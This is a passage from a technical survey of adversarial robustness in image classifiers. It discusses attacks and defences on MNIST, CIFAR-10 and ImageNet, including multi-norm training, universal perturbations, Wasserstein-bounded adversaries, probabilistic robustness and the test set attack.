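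Mądry and colleagues tested the MNIST network against ℓ2 perturbations using PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Other kinds of attack soon produced much lower accuracy.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used the elastic-net attack (EAD). It searches for a perturbation that causes an error while keeping a weighted sum of the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm small. The ℓ1 term favours large changes to a few pixels. Sharma and Chen built their images from 1,000 test digits on three ordinary networks and transferred them to the robust one. A confidence setting determines how clearly the ordinary networks must err. Higher confidence makes the images transfer better but also requires larger changes. These are the results when any wrong answer counted as a success, with average sizes for the successful images:

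| Attack | Success rate | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 0.80 | 2.64 | 19.2 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 0.97 | 4.19 | 34.3 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 5.84 | 57.7 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 13.27 | 270.5 |

PGD could also fool the network almost every time, but only by changing the image almost five times as much in total as EAD did at confidence 50. Sharma and Chen judged from sample images that the EAD digits looked much less distorted than PGD digits with perturbations of similar ℓ∞ size. The distances alone can't confirm that the digits kept their labels, because Goodfellow had found a real 4 and a real 9 only 2.83 apart in ℓ2.

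Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, added attacks that need only the network's answers. Their pointwise attack scatters black and white specks over the image until the network errs, then restores the altered pixels one by one as long as the error persists. They found that the smallest successful perturbations in ℓ2 and ℓ0 were as small for the MIT network as for undefended ones. They also easily found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with high certainty, and such images are enough for an unconstrained attacker.

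Mądry and colleagues describe the probable cause in an appendix. The first layer of the MNIST network has 32 filters, but after adversarial training it used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes max(0, αx − β) for every pixel x, where α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, an attacker who raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 leaves the output at 0, so the filter removes the change. Raising the pixel to 0.9 gives an output of 0.4, so the change gets through. The filters therefore protect well against small changes to every pixel but hardly at all against large changes to a few.

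The filter also explains how PGD could make the network look robust in ℓ2. The filter's output is flat for pixel values near black, so it masks the gradient just as rounding does. An attack that tries adding a bright speck doesn't need the gradient, so masking doesn't stop it.

Maini, Wong and Kolter found the same pattern in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They trained their own network with the MIT architecture at ε = 0.3 and attacked it with and without gradients. Its robust accuracy was 90.3% against ℓ∞ attacks, 13.6% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, and 4.2% against ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 10. Across their MNIST networks, thresholding filters were associated with weakness to gradient-free ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

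Rounding each pixel to black or white works unusually well as a defense on MNIST because nearly all the pixels are already close to one or the other. According to Schott and colleagues, the MIT network does not do much better in ℓ∞ than a network that only rounds its input this way. The MIT network's high score at ε = 0.3 therefore reflects a peculiarity of the dataset as well as the training method.

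Schott and colleagues proposed a classifier called analysis by synthesis, which learns a separate generative model of each digit and gives an image the label of the model that best accounts for it. In the figures that Maini and colleagues quote from that work, it reached 80% accuracy for an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 but only 8% for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A version that rounded the pixels first reached 39% and 77%. Even within ℓ∞, the ranking of networks depends on the budget, since the MIT network beat the rounding version at 0.3 but would have lost to it at 0.35.

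### Sets that contain other digits

A larger perturbation set covers more attacks, but it may also contain images whose correct label has changed, and the objective then trains the network to misclassify them. The uniformly grey image that becomes possible above ε = 0.5 is an extreme case. With real digits, the problem appears at much smaller ℓ2 distances. A network that labelled every image within 4.5 of Goodfellow's 4 as a 4 would also label his 9 as a 4. Mądry and colleagues themselves noted that ℓ2 perturbations of size 4 could make people misclassify digits too. High accuracy at 4.5 was therefore not clearly a good sign, even before other attacks showed that the network's true accuracy was lower.

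Sharma and Chen retrained the MIT network with larger ℓ∞ budgets. At 0.3 it had a natural accuracy of 98.16% and a robust accuracy of 91.14%. At 0.4 both fell to 11.35%, which is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set (1,135 of 10,000 images), so the network was apparently classifying every image as a 1. Sharma and Chen found the failure understandable because changes that large are plainly visible.

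Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though. At ε = 0.4 a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6, so rounding at 0.5 would still restore both. Other researchers later used a different training method to build a network that is provably robust at ε = 0.4 on 87% of the test digits.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked that certified network with changes that stayed within the ball but altered what people saw in the image. The network kept its original answer. Its certificate was still mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the old label for images that now showed something else. The network agreed with human labellers 60% of the time on images altered by an automatic method, and 12% of the time on images the researchers altered by hand, which is about the rate of random guessing.

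Jacobsen and colleagues had described such images in 2019 as invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network fails to respond to a change that matters. They found that networks trained for robustness within a norm ball were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended networks. This follows from the objective, which rewards giving the same answer throughout the ball. The invalid images in the CIFAR-10 human study suggest that the problem extends beyond handwritten digits.

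A single budget can be both too small and too large. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 excludes adding one white speck to a black background, which leaves any digit readable, but it allows changes that make people read the image as a different digit.

### Training on a union of balls

Training on several norm balls together can cover more attacks. The perturbation set becomes their union, so the adversary may use any perturbation that lies in at least one ball. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies for this, both of which run a separate PGD search in each ball. The "max" strategy trains on the result with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. If the searches in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 reach losses of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, "max" uses only the ℓ1 perturbation and "avg" uses all three.

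Maini and colleagues combined the searches in a method called multi steepest descent (MSD):

1. From the current perturbation, take one gradient step of the kind suited to each norm.
2. Return each result to the ball for its norm.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and repeat from there.

They tested each network on 1,000 images, using many attacks with and without gradients, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. The MNIST results were as follows:

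| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 2.0 | ℓ1, 10 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| ℓ2 only | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Max | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Avg | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

For CIFAR-10 they used smaller ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets:

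| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

On MNIST, the MSD network, which is trained for the union, is almost 28 points less robust in ℓ∞ than the network trained for ℓ∞ alone. On CIFAR-10 the gap is less than 3 points. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that some trade-off between kinds of robustness is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. The two tables suggest that the size of the trade-off varies greatly between datasets.

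The highest loss in a union is the highest of the separate maxima, so "max" would find the true worst case if each of its searches found its own maximum. Since it trails MSD, its searches must be failing. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues found that nearly all the networks they trained kept above 50% accuracy under gradient attacks alone, and that a gradient-free attack caused most of the further drop. The separate searches had again produced masked gradients. MSD was also easier to tune. About 40% of its MNIST training runs reached 50% robust accuracy against a mix of both kinds of attack, whereas only 10% of the "max" runs got past 40%.

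Adding norm balls helps only with attacks that someone has thought to describe by a norm. Even the union of the three balls does not contain the attacks of Gilmer and colleagues. A white line over 20 black pixels has an ℓ∞ size of 1, an ℓ2 size of about 4.5 and an ℓ1 size of 20, at least twice the MNIST budget in each norm.

### Perceptual distances and unforeseen attacks

In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues tried to avoid listing norms by defining the perturbation set with a perceptual distance, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network. Images that look alike to people tend to produce similar activations. They trained classifiers against every change within a fixed perceptual distance, then tested them on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes. The five test attacks included ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, spatial distortion and recolouring. Against all five together,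 the perceptually trained networks were more than twice as accurate as the next best, although they had not trained on any of them.

That is better evidence of generality than a high score in one ball. But a neural network computes the distance, and Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that it is awkward to judge robustness with the same kind of model whose robustness is in doubt. An attacker might find an image that looks quite different to people but that the network rates as close. The distance also measures how similar two images look, while a content-preserving attacker can change an image's appearance as long as its content stays the same. A change to a digit's background is easy to see, so a set of barely visible changes excludes the background attack by design.

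Gilmer and colleagues suggested a more practical test, in which developers collect families of changes that preserve content and keep some of them out of training. The held-out families stand in for attacks that the developers failed to foresee. Holding them out matters because networks can become very good at distortions they were trained on. For example, networks trained on CAPTCHAs, the warped text that websites use to exclude bots, can read it better than people. But random changes are milder than changes an adversary has optimised, so a good score on held-out random changes is weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker.

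Kaufmann and colleagues built a test that addresses this weakness. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, includes eighteen new attacks outside the usual norms, such as snow-like patterns, and each attack is optimised against the network under test. Developers must not train on these attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that existing measures of robustness did not capture how well a network withstood unforeseen attacks, and that other training strategies did better than the standard ones. A network could still do well on all eighteen attacks and fail on another, but the benchmark penalises training methods that protect only against the attacks they use.

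### Multi-norm tests in 2026

Talluri attacked ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with published ℓ∞ scores from 43% to 71%, in several norms. The ℓ1 attack was EAD, which Sharma and Chen had used on the MNIST network. On average, a network's robust accuracy in its worst norm was 23.5 points below its ℓ∞ score, and ℓ∞-trained networks were consistently least robust in ℓ1.

The figure needs some caution because the gap between average and worst-case robustness is 23.5 points in the abstract but 11.2 in the results section. The size of the drop also depends on the budgets, and Talluri's ℓ1 budgets ranged from 1 to 10. The evidence that robustness drops is much stronger than the evidence for how much, since the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network of Maini and colleagues lost 35 points when they added the other two norms, and ℓ1 caused nearly all of the loss.

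Talluri also cites a larger benchmark from 2023, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved across the models, but they did worse than random guessing under the worst attack.

### A security model and a research tool

Gilmer and colleagues argue from results like these that researchers should stop presenting norm-ball defences as security work unless they can name an attacker whose limits match the norm ball. They write that greater robustness has "no clear relationship to security" unless researchers know what attackers can do. They prefer work that starts from an observed attack, such as the spam filter that Sculley and colleagues designed to withstand the deliberate misspelling of telltale words. The filter could still make mistakes in the worst case, but spammers were using that trick at the time.

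Goodfellow added a footnote defending small-norm research that reveals something fundamental about deep networks, because it may matter for security later. In 2014, he and his colleagues had originally expected that whatever solved the toy problem would help with other problems too. The paper acknowledges that by 2018 the best solutions optimised the norm-ball score directly and did not seem to generalise.

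The MNIST network supports the security objection. It also counts heavily against the original hope, because adversarial training produced a filter that works for one norm and one unusual dataset. The footnote's more modest claim is better supported. Researchers could trace the failure to three first-layer filters because the network was small and the rules were exact, and MSD, which did much better across norms, modifies the same PGD search.

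## Shared perturbations, shared budgets and random perturbations

The min-max objective gives each image its own perturbation, chosen independently of the others. An attacker may instead compute a single perturbation in advance and add it to every image, or divide a fixed total amount of distortion among many images. The perturbation may also be random noise, with no attacker involved. A network trained against separate worst cases already covers some of these situations, and a small example shows which.

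### Four images and two perturbations

Suppose a test set consists of four images, A, B, C and D, and the perturbation set contains only u and v. The network errs on A and B under u, on C under v, and on D under neither. Its error rate depends on who chooses what:

| Choice | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin picks u or v for each image | A, B and C, each half the time | 3/8 |
| The attacker picks one perturbation for all images | A and B, under u | 1/2 |
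| The attacker picks a perturbation for each image | A, B and C | 3/4 |
| The attacker also picks the image | Always, for example A under u | 1 |

The 3/4 is the error rate in the standard game, also called the expectimax metric. RobustBench's robust accuracy is one minus an estimate of this error rate.

The order is the same for every fixed model. Write e(x, δ) = 1 if the model errs on x + δ and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q be any probability distribution over the perturbation set S. Then

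$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}[e(x,\delta)] \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{E}_x[e(x,\delta)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_{\delta\in S} e(x,\delta)\big] \;\le\; \max_x\max_{\delta\in S} e(x,\delta)$$

The average result over perturbations can't exceed the result of the attacker's best one. Choosing a perturbation separately for each image does at least as well as sharing one, because the attacker could still use the best shared perturbation on every image. The average over images can't exceed the result for the worst image. The first two inequalities also hold with the loss L in place of e, so ρ(θ) is an upper bound on the average loss under any random or shared perturbation from S.

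More elaborate coordination doesn't help the attacker either. If an attacker sees 100 images at once and plans all the perturbations together, the expected number of errors is the sum of 100 error probabilities, none of which exceeds the expectimax metric. This holds even if the images or the errors are dependent, as long as each image on its own follows the data distribution. Dependence changes only how errors cluster. If three quarters of images are vulnerable, 100 independent draws give about 75 errors, while 100 identical frames of one random scene give either 0 or 100, averaging 75.

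The argument holds only if the images are drawn at random and the model processes each input separately. An attacker who picks an input and repeats it violates the first condition, and a model that responds to several inputs jointly violates the second.

### One perturbation for every image

A shared perturbation can be surprisingly effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small change that would alter a network's answer on most photographs. Their algorithm builds it up gradually:

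1. Start with a perturbation v of zero.
2. Take a training image whose label v does not yet change, find the smallest further change that brings it to the border of another class, and add that change to v.
3. If v has left the norm ball, return it to the nearest point of the ball.
4. Go on to the next image, and repeat the whole pass until v changes enough labels.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed one perturbation v, shared by all images, for each of six networks, using 10,000 ImageNet training photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels out of 255. On 50,000 other photographs, adding v changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels, depending on the network.

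This fooling ratio counts changed labels, not errors. If a network was already wrong on 30% of the photographs, a fooling ratio of 78% guarantees errors on only 48%, because every wrong label might have changed to the right one, although this is very unlikely with 1,000 classes. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy directly and reduced it to less than 20% on several ImageNet networks with their own universal attack.

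Random perturbations change far fewer labels than universal ones. On one network, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed 85% of the labels, compared with 10% for random vectors of the same norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to similarities between the decision boundaries near different images. For each image, they computed the direction of the shortest path to a boundary, and most of these directions lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector drawn from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed 38% of the labels on new images.

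Universal perturbations suit an attacker who can't run a search on every image. A perturbation computed from only 500 training photographs, one for every two classes, changed more than 30% of the labels on one network. The attacker also doesn't need the target's parameters, since a perturbation computed for one of the six networks changed more than 53% of the labels on each of the other five.

Training on a fixed collection of universal perturbations helped little. The researchers computed ten of them for the most vulnerable network and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to about half the images. A newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before this training. After a second round with ten new perturbations, a newly computed one changed 80.0%. As in the standard game, an adversary who moves after the defender can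 compute a new attack.

Shafahi and colleagues therefore let the perturbation change throughout training. Their objective puts the maximum outside the sum, so all N training images share one δ:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

For each batch, the program takes one gradient step on the parameters and one on δ, then carries δ over to the next batch. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, whereas 7-step PGD training takes about eight times as much.

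When they computed universal attacks, they also capped the loss of each image. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single image can dominate the average. Suppose one perturbation gives one image in 100 a loss of 1,000 and the other 99 a loss of zero, for an average of 10. Another fools all 100 images with a loss of 2 each, for an average of 2. With a cap of 5 per image, the averages become 0.05 and 2, and the search selects the perturbation that fools every image.

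They tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| FGSM, separate perturbations | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, separate perturbations | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal, shared perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The PGD-trained network lost only about one point of accuracy to the universal attack, although it had not been trained on shared perturbations. The wide MIT network, which had the same natural accuracy, fell to 45.8% when PGD searched for a separate perturbation for each image. The network trained on a shared perturbation had about 6 points more natural accuracy than the PGD-trained one, so it is the better choice if the attacker can use only one perturbation. But robustness to separate perturbations implies robustness to a shared one, and the reverse does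 not hold. For example, the FGSM-trained network here kept 51.0% accuracy under a universal attack, while the MIT group's FGSM-trained networks misclassified every image under PGD.

All this holds only if both attackers are limited to the same ball. On ImageNet, universal attacks usually have a budget of 10 levels, while separate perturbations of 2 levels are often enough to do considerable damage. A network trained for the smaller budget has no guarantee at the larger one. Shafahi and colleagues considered PGD training at 10 levels impossible on a dataset that large, which gave them a reason to train against the shared perturbation directly.

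### Moving the whole distribution

A different kind of adversary replaces the whole data distribution D with another distribution D′, and the network then receives its inputs from D′. With the right limit on D′, this adversary is exactly as powerful as one that alters each image separately.

The limit uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan states where each image goes, and it may divide an image's probability among several destinations. Every plan has a longest move. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, written W∞, is the smallest longest move that any plan can achieve. A move that changes the label counts as infinitely long, so the adversary can alter only the images. The equivalence is

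$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] \;=\; \max_{D':\,W_\infty(D,D')\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves the equality in terms of the two adversaries. Moving every image to its worst perturbation moves no image more than ε, so the result is a permitted D′ whose average loss is the left-hand side. The right-hand side is therefore at least as large as the left. Conversely, any permitted D′ can be produced by a plan that moves no image more than ε. Every image then ends up inside its own ball, where its loss can't exceed the maximum on the left, so the left-hand side is at least as large as the right. The two sides are therefore equal.

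The equality needs some technical conditions. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) assumes a loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) point out that the image-by-image form lacks rigour when the classifier can be any measurable function. They instead use a distributional form, in which the penalty for a move is zero up to ε and infinite beyond it, and report that it has the same minimax value.

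A universal perturbation is the special case in which the plan moves every image by the same δ. D′ can't change how often each image comes up. If a tenth of the original images are trucks, a tenth of the images in D′ are altered trucks. Concentrating all the probability on one known mistake would require moving most images much farther than ε, so the "worst-case distribution" in this theorem is the worst only among distributions that can be reached by moving each image at most ε.

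The equivalence does extend the guarantee to one other kind of attack. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) considers an attacker who alters the training images, but not their labels, so that a network trained on them will do badly on unaltered images. If the altered distribution is within ε of the original, the original is also within ε of the altered one, so the average loss on the original images can't exceed the worst-case loss around the altered ones. For example, a network with a worst-case loss of 0.07 on the altered distribution has an average loss of at most 0.07 on the original, even though it never trained on those images.

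### A budget for the average move

The ∞-Wasserstein limit applies to every move. Other Wasserstein distances limit an average, so the attacker can save distortion on some images and spend it on others. For the 2-Wasserstein distance, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|x'-x\|^2} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

where x′ is the place to which the plan moves x. With a budget of 8 levels, the squared moves may average 64. An attacker who leaves 99 images in every 100 alone can move the remaining one by 80 levels.

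Suppose four images need changes of 2, 6, 10 and 14 levels to cause an error. If each image can change by at most 8 levels, the attacker can cause errors on the first two. If the limit instead applies to the average squared change, with a maximum of 64, the squares can add up to 4 × 64 = 256. The first three images need only 4 + 36 + 100 = 140, so the attacker can cause errors on all three. The remaining 116 is less than the 196 needed for the fourth.

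An average budget is never weaker than an individual budget of the same size, since moves that are all at most ε also average at most ε. Robustness to an individual budget of ε therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to an average budget of ε. But a defender who knows the error rate at a larger individual budget can roughly bound the error rate under the average budget. At most one image in four can move more than 2ε, because otherwise the squared moves would average more than ε². The error rate under the average budget is therefore at most the error rate at 2ε plus 25 percentage points. At 3ε the extra term is about 11 points, but the network has to withstand changes of 24 levels instead of 16.

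An average budget weakens Goodfellow's label argument for the ball, because it doesn't limit how much any single image can change. The labels of some CIFAR-10 photographs already stop fitting at 8 levels, and an attacker who changes most images less can change a few by much more than that.

The best plan is hard to find because the images share a budget, so the best perturbation for one depends on all the others. One way around this is to penalize distortion at a fixed rate instead, so that each image can be attacked separately again. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi trained this way in 2018, according to *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025). However, nobody knows in advance which budget a given rate corresponds to. In the example above, suppose the attacker gains 1 for each error and loses 1/150 for each squared level of distortion.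 An attack is then worthwhile if it needs less than about 12.2 levels, so the attacker fools three images and uses a total of 140 squared levels. This is the best plan for an average budget of √(140/4), or 5.9 levels, rather than the intended 8.

Bai and colleagues keep the shared budget and approximate the best attack under it. For small budgets, this attack moves each image in the direction of FGSM, by a distance proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. If these sums are 1 and 7 for two images, their root-mean-square is 5, so a budget of 8 levels moves the images by 1.6 and 11.2 levels. Bai and colleagues repeat this step 20 times. They use a modified version of AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio that becomes flat once an image is misclassified, so the attack stops adding distortion to that image.

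They applied the attack to five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with a budget of 8/255, then trained each network for up to 20 more passes on the original dataset. The extra training used TRADES with the average budget in place of the individual one. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after:

| Network | Natural | Individual budget | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019, original images | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
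| 2024, original images | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| 2020, extra photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 2023, synthetic images | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 2023, synthetic images (another network) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Before the extra training, the average budget lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points more than the individual one. Part of that difference arises because the attack used for the individual budget maximised cross-entropy, which can miss errors. RobustBench's best known figure for the TRADES network is 53.08%, which reduces its gap from 14 points to about 10. That is still a large drop in accuracy for the same average distortion.

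The extra training raised accuracy under the average budget by 1 to 10 points for all five networks, but lowered natural accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The networks trained on additional photographs or synthetic images also lost some robustness to the individual budget. Bai and colleagues propose preventing this by training from scratch on a combination of both objectives, but they left it for later work because of the computation it needs.

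### Most perturbations instead of all

Probabilistic robustness replaces the maximum over S with the probability that a network still classifies an image correctly after a random perturbation from a stated distribution. One can also count an image as robust if at most a share τ of its perturbations cause an error. In the first four-image example, half of the perturbations cause an error on each of A, B and C. With τ = 1/2, all four images count as robust, and with any smaller τ, only D does.

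In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed training for "most" perturbations because they considered the worst case too conservative. One training objective of this kind is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen share of random perturbations, those with the highest losses. With 100 random perturbations and a share of 5%, it is the average of the five highest losses. A share of 100% gives the plain average, and the value approaches the maximum loss as the share shrinks.

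*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* states that, in theory, a probabilistically robust classifier can match the natural accuracy of the best possible classifier in high-dimensional settings. Learning one takes no more examples than ordinary training, while learning a classifier that is robust to the worst case can take arbitrarily many.

The construction of Tsipras and colleagues helps explain this. In it, a classifier averages 10,000 weak features, and an adversary defeats it by shifting each feature by 0.06 in the harmful direction. If the shifts have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the average typically changes by only 0.06/√10,000 = 0.0006. The classifier keeps almost all its accuracy under these random shifts, so robustness to them requires giving up almost no standard accuracy.

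Probabilistic robustness gives no guarantee against an attacker. Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness over the same set, by the inequalities above, but the reverse doesn't hold, however high the probability is. Harmful perturbations may fill only one millionth of the ball around every image, and a gradient search can still find them. Random sampling can miss even larger regions. If 3% of perturbations cause errors, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 5% of the time.

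In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir make the trade-off measurable. They prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and derive a training method, PAT, from it. The bound works like the ln 2 bound for the min-max objective, but uses the average loss over random perturbations instead of the maximum. The share of random perturbations that cause errors is at most their average loss divided by ln 2 (about 0.693).

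They measured probabilistic robustness with 100 random perturbations per image, at noise scales from 0.1 to 0.2, or about 26 to 51 levels. The worst-case test was 20-step PGD within 8 levels. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic, noise 0.1 | Probabilistic, noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
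| FGSM | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Some of the probabilistic figures are higher than the natural accuracy, so they presumably count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The figures reveal little about robustness to an attacker. The FGSM-trained network withstood almost 89% of the weaker random perturbations, yet PGD fooled it on practically every image.

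Compared with PGD training, PAT gained 0.3 points at the lower noise scale and 3.6 at the higher one, but lost 13.3 points under PGD attack. The paper calls this loss a "nominal decrease", which is hard to accept for a network that has to face attackers. The loss would matter less for a camera whose only disturbance is sensor noise. PAT's attack also takes 100 steps per image, against 10 for PGD training, whereas Robey and Chamon's group had reported needing considerably less computation than adversarial training.

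It is also doubtful that the switch from worst case to probability caused these differences. PAT uses noisy gradient steps to search for perturbed images with a high loss, then gives images with a higher loss less weight in the update. In the ideal version, the weights cancel the effect of the search, and the method amounts to training on random noise. The practical version gives an image with loss L a weight of e^(−0.001L), so an image with a loss of 5 still has 99.5% of the weight of one with a loss of zero. This makes the practical version very close to ordinary adversarial training with a different attack.

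Zhang and colleagues credit the weights with a gain of up to 3 points at the higher noise scale, but results may vary by more than that between training runs. When they added the same weights to FGSM training, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 42.63% for one network on CIFAR-10 and stayed near zero for another.

The change of attack offers a simpler explanation. During training, PAT penalises the squared ℓ2 distance from the original image instead of restricting perturbations to an ℓ∞ ball. Maini and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 networks trained only on ℓ2 perturbations were much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks than those trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. Some or all of the 13 points may therefore come from training in one norm and testing in another. Training both methods on the same ball, with one averaging over it and the other maximising over it, would separate the two effects.

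## Repeating one mistake: the test set attack

An attacker who can choose the starting point can submit ordinary photographs, without perturbing them, until the network gets one wrong, then keep resubmitting that photograph. Goodfellow called this the "test set attack" in his 2018 lecture and worked out its error rate the following year. A network with a natural error rate of 2% makes about 200 mistakes on 10,000 fresh photographs, but about 9,950 in 10,000 submissions if the attacker keeps repeating the first mistake.

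In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues described a version of the attack without the repetition. Their attacker either submits a randomly drawn image unchanged and hopes the network gets it wrong, or submits test images until it gets one wrong. Every defence they had surveyed was vulnerable to this, because each one had some reported errors on unaltered test images. They cited eleven papers whose defences increased those errors, which makes the defended network easier to attack this way than the undefended one.

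Goodfellow treats the repeated version as a violation of independence. Strictly, it also changes the distribution, because the later inputs all come from the photographs the network gets wrong.

### Expectimax and the true worst case

Goodfellow objects that the expectimax metric isn't truly a worst case, because the starting point is random. In the earlier example with four images, the metric was 3/4, but an attacker who could also choose the image caused an error every time.

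A deterministic classifier's true worst-case error rate is 0% if it is right on every input the attacker can submit, and 100% otherwise. All the networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would have a rate of 100%, so this measure can't rank them. They do differ in how long an attacker has to search for the first mistake.

### The error rate under repetition

Let r be the natural error and m the number of queries the attacker can make. Each fresh photograph has a chance r of causing a mistake, so the first mistake takes 1/r tries on average. Goodfellow counts all the remaining queries as errors:

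$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

With r = 0.02 and m = 10,000, the search takes 50 tries and leaves 9,950 repeats, for an error rate of 99.5%. Goodfellow gives 99.51% because the fiftieth try is also a mistake. The search time 1/r doesn't depend on m, so for any r above zero, the error rate approaches 100% as m grows.

Holding the error rate to 5% requires 1/r to be 9,500, so r must be roughly 10⁻⁴. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison, at 99.5% accuracy, makes mistakes at nearly 50 times that rate.

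Even 10⁻⁴ is too lenient, because the formula replaces a random waiting time with its average. This makes little difference when the wait is short compared with m. But at r = 10⁻⁴ the average wait is 10,000 tries, so the formula gives an error rate of zero for an attacker with 10,000 tries. That attacker actually finds a mistake 63% of the time, often with many queries left to repeat it.

An exact average is easy to derive. Query k causes an error if the first mistake has turned up by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. Averaging this over all m queries gives

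$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-r)^k\big] = 1-\frac{(1-r)\,\big[1-(1-r)^m\big]}{rm}$$

For m = 10,000, the two calculations compare as follows:

| Natural error r | Average wait | Goodfellow's formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | Below zero | 4.8% |

Keeping the average error rate at 5% therefore requires an r of about 10⁻⁵, a tenth of Goodfellow's figure, so the correction strengthens his argument.

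### The 2017 networks under the attack

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. An attacker trying randomly chosen test images would therefore need an average of 1/0.048, or about 21, tries to find a mistake by the ordinarily trained network, and 1/0.127, or about 8, to find one by the PGD-trained network.

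The difference between the two networks hardly matters over 10,000 queries, because the attacker reaches an error rate of 99.8% against the ordinary network and 99.9% against the PGD-trained one. It matters more when queries are scarce. An attacker with five tries has a 22% chance of finding a mistake in the ordinary network and a 49% chance in the PGD-trained one.

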